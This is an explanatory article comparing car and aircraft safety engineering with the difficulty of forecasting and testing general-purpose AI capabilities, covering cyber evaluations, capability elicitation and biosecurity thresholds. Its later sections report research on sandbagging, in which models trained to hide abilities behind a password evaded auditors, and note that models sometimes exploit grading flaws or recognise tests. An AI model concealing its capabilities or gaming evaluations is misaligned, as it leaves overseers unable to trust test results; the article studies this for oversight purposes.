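# Can safety requirements for general-purpose AI models be written before their capabilities are known?

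## What does it mean to write safety requirements first?

A safety requirement is a statement of what a system or its developer must do or avoid to keep harm acceptably unlikely, and it can be checked against evidence. In requirements-first engineering, engineers set these requirements before they design a product, then test the finished product against them. This is normal practice in aviation, the car industry and other fields where failures can kill people.

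Writing safety requirements first suits general-purpose AI models poorly. These models are trained for no single task and can be used for a very wide range of them, and developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it. Several AI companies have nevertheless published, in advance, the levels of ability at which they would add protections, and some have revised those levels after seeing test results. These revisions may be ordinary learning or a way of excusing whatever the tests found. Judging which requires some knowledge of how the conventional practice works and what it depends on.

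### A braking system, from intended use to test

Car makers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for the US road safety agency, applies the opening stage of the standard to an ordinary brake system with antilock brakes, traction control and electronic stability control. The assessment was possible without a particular car because this stage can come before anyone knows the details of the design.

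The analysts started by listing 23 functions of the brakes, such as producing braking torque when the driver presses the pedal and keeping the wheels from locking. They applied seven prompts, such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "not requested", to each function and wrote down the resulting malfunctions. They found 171 malfunctions, 159 of which could endanger the vehicle. After merging these results with those of a second method, they had nine hazards, including unintended deceleration and loss of braking.

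Each hazard then needed a grade, which under ISO 26262 depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the driving situation arises, and how well those involved could avoid the harm. For loss of braking, one of the worst situations was a driver braking hard at 40 to 100 km/h in heavy traffic. A crash could kill, the situation may take up more than a tenth of driving time, and the driver could do little to avoid the harm. The highest rating on all three scales gives level D, the strictest of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels. Each step down on any scale lowers the level by one letter, and below A ordinary quality management is enough. The ratings still depend on judgement, and the analysts never agreed on how well a driver could control a car that accelerated by itself.

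The letter sets a tolerable failure rate. At level D, the target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal is 10 per billion hours, or 10⁻⁸ an hour, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). Levels B and C allow ten times as many. If a million cars each ran for 300 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁸ would mean about three such failures a year across the fleet. This kind of figure expresses a risk tolerance, which is the acceptable level of expected harm, stated as probability and severity. Software does not wear out at random as hardware does, so for software the letter determines how engineers must work. For handling errors at level C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system sheds functions in a controlled way, and at level D engineers also need independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis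 of ISO 26262* (2017).

The next step is to turn the hazards into safety goals, which keep the hazards' letters. The goal for lost braking is to "prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions." Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements from eight such goals, including 91 requirements for the electronic control module. For example, the system must check the antilock function periodically. If two redundant parts share a job, a power failure in one must not affect the other. If the module cannot confirm its communication links at start-up, it must move to a safe state within a set time, such as by switching off the antilock function, and show the driver an amber warning light.

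Once the safety requirements are written, engineers design the system and then verify it. They draw the process as a V, in which each level of specification on the way down has a matching test on the way up. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how, for software, verification tests check the software safety requirements and integration tests check the architecture. To test the braking goal, Becker and colleagues proposed a fast drive in heavy traffic with a hard stop, during which testers short-circuit a wheel speed sensor, swap the left and right sensor connections, or cut power to the unit that regulates brake pressure. The car passes if it detects the fault, still brakes adequately, enters a safe state and alerts the driver.

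In such a document, engineers settle the hazard, the goal and the form of the test early, but they can leave some values open. Becker and colleagues marked many values "TBD", including how far braking may fall short of what the driver asked for and how many seconds the move to a safe state may take, since these depend on the particular car.

Aircraft certification follows the same pattern with stricter figures. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases the allowed probability of a failure on the severity of its effects. The table gives the values from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for makers of large aircraft.

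| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

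In addition, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it looks. The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the accident record and an estimate of how many failure conditions could be fatal. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European advisory text, started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. The target for all aircraft systems together is ten times stricter, at 10⁻⁷ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so dividing 10⁻⁷ by 100 gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

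### What the sequence takes for granted

All of this assumes that the use is known. Analysts could list 23 functions because everybody knows what brakes do. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim survey by 75 experts chaired by Bengio, defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. One model may draft contracts, debug programs and tutor chemistry students, and its users keep finding uses that the developer never considered. An analyst can't apply a prompt like "more than intended" to a function when nobody has stated what was intended. The unit of measurement also becomes doubtful. Industrial standards count dangerous failures per hour, or per use for equipment that runs only occasionally (*Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, 2020). A failure rate averaged over uses as different as recipes and network intrusions would reveal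 little about the intrusions.

The sequence also needs known operating conditions. Becker and colleagues assumed a driver who was neither impaired nor distracted, tyres that gripped, and other vehicle systems in working order. The FAA judges equipment within the operating limits in the aircraft's flight manual, and it excludes sabotage from its definition of external events. For a public AI model, people trying to defeat its protections are part of normal operation, and customers connect it to tools and data that may not have existed when its developer trained it. Requirements can still be written when conditions are too open-ended to set a failure rate, as aviation shows in a milder case. Emergency evacuations vary so much that the FAA found no way to put probabilities on them, so it exempts evacuation equipment from the probability rule and asks for particular design features or reliability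 demonstrations instead.

Writing safety requirements first also assumes that somebody designed each part to perform a stated function. A wheel speed sensor measures wheel speed because an engineer specified that it should. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 126 studies. It explains that programmers build traditional software deductively, by turning explicit requirements into code, while AI systems develop inductively, by learning from data, which makes their behaviour hard to anticipate. Writing the specification was among the most common difficulties in those studies.

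This also removes a fallback. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex, integrated systems, because nobody can determine all their possible states. Manufacturers compensate with what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined search for errors in the requirements, design and implementation. If a general-purpose model turns out to be good at finding security holes in software, there may be no requirement covering that skill and no separately designed component that an inspector could check against one.

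Finally, in this sequence, failure means departing from the specification. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) reproduces ISO 26262's definition of a failure as the end of an element's ability "to perform a function as required". The FAA similarly says a part fails when it "no longer functions as intended". ISO's *Road vehicles functional safety product development at the hardware level* expressly excludes the nominal performance of systems, including brakes, and ISO (2018) kept that exclusion in the second edition. A model that writes working attack code for a criminal has not failed in this sense; it is dangerous because it did what the user asked competently. Bengio accordingly listed risks from malicious use separately from risks from malfunction.

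The car industry has a partial answer in a companion document, ISO/PAS 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera that meets its specification but still misreads a scene. AI developers can similarly require refusals in the specification, so that helping a criminal counts as a failure, but this only works for dangers somebody has thought to list.

### Terms for AI models

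A model gets its abilities from training. A developer has a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, repeatedly predict text or other data, and changes the values slightly each time to reduce the error. The network learns whatever abilities help it predict, without the developer specifying each one. In post-training, the developer then shows the model examples of good answers and rewards it for responses that people prefer or that a program can verify. This makes the model useful, trains it to refuse some requests, and can add further abilities.

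A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts, equips or further trains it well, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Suppose a model declines every request for attack code, but after a little extra training it stops refusing and writes code that works. It already had the capability before the extra training, but its propensity to use it was low. The difference matters most if someone steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because the thief can retrain it at leisure.

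An evaluation is a structured test of either property. It may be a set of exam questions, a simulated computer network to break into, or a trial comparing people who have the model's help with people who do not. Measuring capability requires capability elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. Bengio wrote in 2024 that the capabilities of general-purpose AI were "difficult to estimate reliably and define precisely".

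A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as filters on its use, protection of its weights, or monitoring. For example, a threshold might be the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. "Substantial help" has no unit, unlike 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, so someone has to supply an operationalization, which is a concrete test or rule for judging whether a model has met the threshold.

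Frontier safety policies set out the capability thresholds, safeguards and decision process that a developer publishes for severe risks. The first appeared in 2023 as voluntary commitments. They serve some of the same purposes as safety standards for cars or aircraft. However, while the FAA writes its own rules and decides whether an aircraft complies, under a voluntary policy the company being assessed generally writes the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and judges the outcome.

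An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards if a stated capability appears. A company might promise that if a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, it will not release the model without certain protections. It can make this promise without knowing when, or whether, the capability will arrive, which makes such commitments attractive for a technology that is hard to predict. Brake engineers write rules of the same form, such as switching off the antilock function if a check fails. But they know what the check measures and that the car can still stop without that function.

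### Hazard, trigger and safeguard

The form of an if-then commitment suggests how to divide the question of whether anyone can write a general-purpose model's safety requirements before knowing its capabilities.

Naming a hazard before a model's capabilities are known requires knowledge of the world more than of the model. People knew that biological weapons were dangerous long before any AI could help make one. The difficulty is with hazards that nobody has identified.

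A company may be unable to measure the dangerous ability that triggers a safety requirement, even if it has described that ability exactly. It may have no test that reliably shows when a model has the ability, or its test may measure something easier.

Safeguards may also be hard to specify before a model's capabilities are known. Protections that suit a model that gives advice may be useless for one that acts on its own for days, and a developer may promise a level of security that nobody yet knows how to build. The brakes, by contrast, had a safe state from the start, because a car with its electronics off still has a pedal and a hydraulic line.

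## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before it is trained?

Triggers for safeguards would be easier to write in advance if developers knew what a model would be able to do before they trained it. They can estimate how well a planned model will predict text and, more roughly, its average score across many tests. It is much harder to predict whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended computer network, or when the first model that can do so will arrive. Capability thresholds usually describe particular skills like this one.

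### Scaling laws

Developers are best at predicting training loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the network and train it on more text. Researchers call the equation for such a curve a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted a well-known one, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, write in this form:

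L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
- D is the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, since no one can predict text perfectly.
- A and B set how much extra loss comes from having a limited network and limited text.
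- α and β set how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

Researchers train a range of smaller models, measure their losses, and choose the values of E, A, B, α and β that fit best. They can then predict the loss of a model that nobody has built by putting in its N and D. If α were one third, making the network ten times larger would shrink the term A/N^α to 46% of its size, and making it 1,000 times larger would shrink the term to a tenth. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget can also choose the best balance of network size and text before training.

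However, loss is an average over everything in the text, including recipes, news and computer code, so a model could become much better at writing attack code with hardly any change in its loss. To predict skills, forecasters also need to know how loss, or the computing power used in training, relates to test scores.

That link holds fairly well for averages. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen (2024) compared training compute with scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks. Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that a single underlying factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Because that factor doesn't explain the rest of the variation, a model can still be unexpectedly good or bad at one thing.

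A developer can't count on avoiding a dangerous skill by leaving it out of training. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees cyberattack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. General progress therefore gives some warning that such skills will improve, but not of when they will become dangerous.

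### The dispute over emergent abilities

The BIG-Bench paper reported in 2022 that models' scores on certain tasks jumped suddenly as the models got larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected such cases and called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This was worrying for safety because a developer might test a series of small models, find no sign of a dangerous ability, and then train a larger model that had it.

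Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), showing that the jumps depended heavily on how researchers scored the answers. A sudden jump on one metric could be a smooth rise on another. Suppose researchers ask a series of increasingly large models to add two large numbers. If an answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, scores may stay close to zero across many models and then rise quickly. The same models may show steady progress if they earn a mark for each correct digit.

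Given Schaeffer and colleagues' result, forecasters may be able to predict an ability before it appears by using a finer measure. The result is less helpful for setting a safety threshold, because many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, an attacker who almost breaks into a company's network steals no data from it.

### How steady progress produces a jump

A model that succeeds at each step of a 20-step attack with probability p completes the whole attack with probability p^20, if every step must work and the steps are independent. The last column of the table shows how likely a tester is to see no successes in ten attempts.

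| Success rate per step (p) | Chance of completing all 20 steps (p^20) | Chance of ten failures in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 89% |
| 0.90 | 12% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 82% | Almost zero |

A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will probably fail all ten attempts at the attack, and so will a much weaker model. A tester who counts only completed attacks can't tell them apart. If the stronger model's success rate on each step then rises to 95%, which is ordinary progress on any single step, it will complete the attack about a third of the time.

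Measuring p directly helps, but small errors in p cause large errors in the predicted chance of success. If a forecaster can only narrow the next model's p to between 0.92 and 0.98, the model's chance of completing the attack could be from 19% to 67%.

The calculation also leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model with p = 0.80 learns to notice when a step has failed and retry it once, with the same chance of success. It then gets through each step 96% of the time, and its chance of completing the attack rises from 1% to 44%. A forecaster who tracked only first-try success would miss this increase, because that rate is still 80%.

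One real example is The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which the AI Security Institute set up a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. If every step were equally hard and each run ended at the first failure, finishing three times in ten would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and the average run would complete about 18 steps. The real average was higher, so these assumptions are only roughly right, perhaps because some later steps were harder than the rest.

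The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. On the same assumptions, that requires a 98.4% success rate per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the completion rate. The later version was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The public would regard both versions as one model, so a forecast that treats each release as a single point can miss these changes.

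### Forecasts and later results

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict how well AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, would do on difficult benchmarks. Companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so the researchers used release dates instead. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings, by release date, on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these ratings to benchmark scores, since a score can't go below zero or above 100%. Finally, they extended the line to predict a future rating and used the curve to convert it into a benchmark score.

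They tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points. It was 8.2 points when they replaced the public's ratings with a combined benchmark score, and 11.9 points when they predicted scores directly from training compute. These results are respectable, but they are weak evidence about forecasts a year or two ahead because some of the test periods lasted only two months.

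In February 2025 the researchers predicted how agents would perform on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions. Their best guess was that well-equipped agents would reach a 90% success rate in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from April 2026 to April 2029. The research group Epoch AI later found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, meaning that it scored close to the maximum. Anthropic gave selected partners access to that model on 7 April 2026. If saturation here means at least 90%, agents reached the milestone about eight months before the best guess, and no later than the first month of the interval.

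The interval extended 28 months past the best guess but only eight months before it. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they had not accounted for the new reasoning models, which do much more computing while working on an answer.

Other forecasters track the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. They estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks it still completes at a chosen success rate, such as 80%. If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, it reaches H after T × log₂(H/H₀) months.

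The AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI models' time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

These revisions make a large difference to planning. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the November rate and 23 months at the February rate. By May 2026, about eight months after that release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the institute's tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. The comparison is rough because there were only six tasks, the institute had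 timed human experts on only some of them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model for this work at the time. But small errors in the timings cannot explain the gap between 23 months and eight.

METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons for software engineering. The institute calculated from METR's results that these horizons had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Two separate sets of tasks showed similar growth, which makes it less likely that the trend came from the design of one test. But the institute wrote that its evidence did not show when AI would reach "any particular capability threshold".

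The institute's tests were also becoming too easy for the models. It limited each model to a fairly low 2.5 million tokens per task because, without the limit, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Forecasters who depend on a fixed set of tests can no longer measure progress well once models pass nearly all of them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, so that new, harder tests could take over as models mastered the old ones. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index mostly measures how well models exploit known software weaknesses. Epoch AI could not say how large an advance Mythos Preview was at finding unknown ones, because no benchmark of that skill was still hard enough to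 show it. An attacker needs both skills, so even a good forecast of the index would cover only part of the danger.

### A network that was meant to last

The AI Security Institute responded to the spring results by building harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the outcome of the hardest one. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier simulations the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but in this one it planted none and added stronger security controls.

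The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute then tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
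|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault had cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol only in July. The institute noted that that model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

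The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude about attacks on real companies. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), they were as follows:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models to limit help with hacking.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them.
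- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, although they still had no login details.
- The models had no internet access.
- The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

The setup error matters most for whether the models could have broken in from outside, since they started more like an attacker who already had a foothold. It probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, unless GPT-5.6 Sol faced a different network. Some of the conditions also made the task harder than a real attack, since real attackers have internet access and real companies offer more ways in. The institute described the results as a lower bound.

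Other tests of two of these models showed a more gradual improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on simulated attacks that a model must carry out from start to finish rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges that use real software and hardware, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on those labelled easy, 15% to 30% on medium and 17% to 39% on hard. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, above hard.

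This is roughly what the 20-step calculation predicts. A substantial but partial improvement on a range of tasks can take a model from never completing one long task to always completing it. But the calculation can't be the whole explanation, because the institute also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. This suggests that they were attempting things older models had not tried, as well as making fewer mistakes. It is hard to see how anyone could have extrapolated this from the older models' success rates.

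Partial scores would also have been harder to use as a warning in Zero Energy, which had no planted route and so no set list of steps that an attacker had to follow. In The Last Ones, the institute could count how many of 32 known steps a model had completed.

### What forecasts can support

Capability forecasts are accurate enough for developers to decide how often to test. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow almost sixfold between annual tests, but only by about a third between tests two months apart. This is a good reason to require testing at short intervals, including during training, even though nobody knows what the tests will find.

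Developers can also use forecasts to set deadlines for preparing safeguards, as long as they work from the early end of the range. In February 2025, a company relying on Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for Cybench would have given itself 22 months to prepare. Using the start of their interval would have given it 14 months, about as long as models actually took to reach the forecast level. Epoch AI's figures suggest a similar margin. If the trend puts a dangerous skill a year away, a jump as large as Mythos Preview's leaves five months, and one at the top of Epoch AI's interval leaves none. A developer that needs a year to secure a model's weights would therefore have to start before the forecast clearly justified it.

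No forecast described here could justify a requirement that depends on a model lacking a particular skill. A company could not responsibly skip its hacking tests because a trend line puts the danger two years away, or promise that a planned model will fall below a threshold because its training loss will be only slightly lower. Rules based on training compute have a related problem, because compute predicts particular skills poorly. The forecasts also don't provide anything like the failure rates in car and aircraft standards, since the cyber forecasts had large errors and, in 2026, mostly underestimated what models could do.

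Even after training, a developer may not know whether a model has crossed a threshold. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

The first model to show a dangerous skill gives people outside the leading companies some warning. The AI Security Institute compared closed models, which companies run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a closed model shows a new hacking skill, software makers and network owners may therefore have about half a year to fix the weaknesses it can exploit before attackers can download a similarly skilled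 model and remove its safeguards.

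## How much does testing reveal once a model exists?

Once a model exists, its developer can test its capabilities instead of forecasting them. The model's score is only a lower bound on what it could do at the same task under better conditions, because it may have failed for lack of time or tools, misread the instructions, or refused to try.

Small samples loosen the bound further. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would take about 300 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

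Scores can also be too high. Models sometimes exploit flaws in the grading, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how reviewers check suspicious runs for this before the group publishes a result. A model that answers virology questions well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. The lower bound applies only to the tested task, and showing that a model could cause real harm takes separate evidence.

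### Capability elicitation, step by step

Testers usually start with prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. Under this definition, a tester could ask a model to translate like a professional but couldn't paste in a French–English dictionary. Prompting needs no training, though it can make a model more expensive to run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates that asking a model to reason step by step costs about ten times as much as asking for a direct answer.

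The next step is to give the model tools and a scaffold, which is a program that runs the model in a loop, carries out its commands and shows it the results. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the model on a larger, separate set. This work, a form of elicitation, mainly takes engineers' time. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on certain tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did.

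Testers can also allow repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, a tester who runs ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who runs 50 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attacker must be able to tell which attempt worked. A hacker can easily tell whether they got in, while checking a result in biology may take weeks of laboratory work.

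Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, reveals the most about a model's abilities. It can stop a model from refusing requests and teach it to apply knowledge it already has. It requires good examples of the task and access to either the model's weights or the developer's training service. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, it doesn't show what the model could do with better tools, and a very large fine-tuning run may teach new abilities rather than reveal existing ones.

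Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well, once enhanced, as an unenhanced model trained with a larger amount C′, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They calculated these gains from other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single one. Developers now build many of the same techniques into their models, so the estimates are mostly of historical interest, but they were early evidence of how much a model's abilities could improve after its original training.

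*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements, taken mostly at the AI Security Institute. The researchers gave leading models much larger token budgets than usual, had them summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space, and let them submit answers repeatedly. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased from its usual level to the new limit.

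| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

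Scores on the software tests had little room to rise because the usual computing budgets were already large. HealthBench scores barely rose even though the starting budget was tiny, so extra computing doesn't help on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25.2 points when testers told it whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't.

The hacking results matter most for safety thresholds. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, so nobody knows where their performance levels off. That budget is twenty times the limit the institute set when it estimated time horizons for cyber tasks. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A developer that tests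 every new model with the same modest budget will therefore tend to underestimate each one by more than the last.

### Hiding an ability to see whether testers find it

Testers rarely know what a model can do at its best, so they can't tell how much their methods miss. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

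For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. If many of the examples were wrong, the model stayed below its real level no matter how many the researchers used. When they had only poor examples but could recognise good answers, they could still recover most of the ability by rewarding the model for good answers, provided the examples weren't too poor.

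*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also used locked models to compare elicitation methods. Later that year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether people could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained in distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Another team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbagging models.

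With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly. Yet training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both sandbaggers. This training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so it could not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. That is a smaller problem for a developer deciding on safeguards, who needs to know what the model can do, even if it's unclear why it did badly before.

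The demonstration had to come from a task on which the models were underperforming. Training on other tasks didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. This is a problem for testing dangerous capabilities, because a developer may not want to write out a correct demonstration of a weapons task, and nobody can write one for a task beyond the ability of human experts. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to.

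Models can already recognise some tests and behave differently in them. A low score therefore proves less if the model could tell it was being tested, whether or not today's models are scheming. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had another AI system review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also relied on OpenAI's answers to questions about whether the results might be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). An outside tester without access to the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers would have had to put less weight on the same scores.

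### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

One clean success can show that a model has a capability. To rule a capability out, a developer needs to argue that better elicitation wouldn't change the result. The usual argument is that the model fails at an easier task that the dangerous one requires. If a model can't spot what went wrong in a standard laboratory procedure, it probably can't guide a beginner through making a virus.

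Once the model passes the easier test, the developer can no longer use this argument to rule out the dangerous capability. Passing doesn't show that the model has the capability either, because guiding a beginner takes more than spotting errors.

METR's time horizons show the same problem. METR estimates a model's horizon from the mix of tasks it completes and fails, so the test needs some tasks that the model can't complete. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest ones, and METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Understanding AI). The estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its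 existing tasks. Longer tasks would help, but METR times most tasks by paying skilled people to complete them, and each timing of a 40-hour task would take an expert a working week.

Test saturation has also weakened developers' own arguments. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic still judged that AI was not doubling the speed of the company's research, but was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

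### Biological weapons and the "zone of ambiguity"

AI companies' thresholds for biological weapons share a core test, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The test is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other resources. Researchers call this extra help uplift. But in the versions the Forum collected, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, while OpenAI used the tools of 2021. No company said how much uplift is significant, and the Forum acknowledged that developers must use their judgement.

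For some time, companies could argue that the risk was low because models did worse than experts on biology questions. That argument no longer held after early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic also ran a short uplift trial that year. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. This kind of trial is quick to run, but it tests only written planning and not laboratory work.

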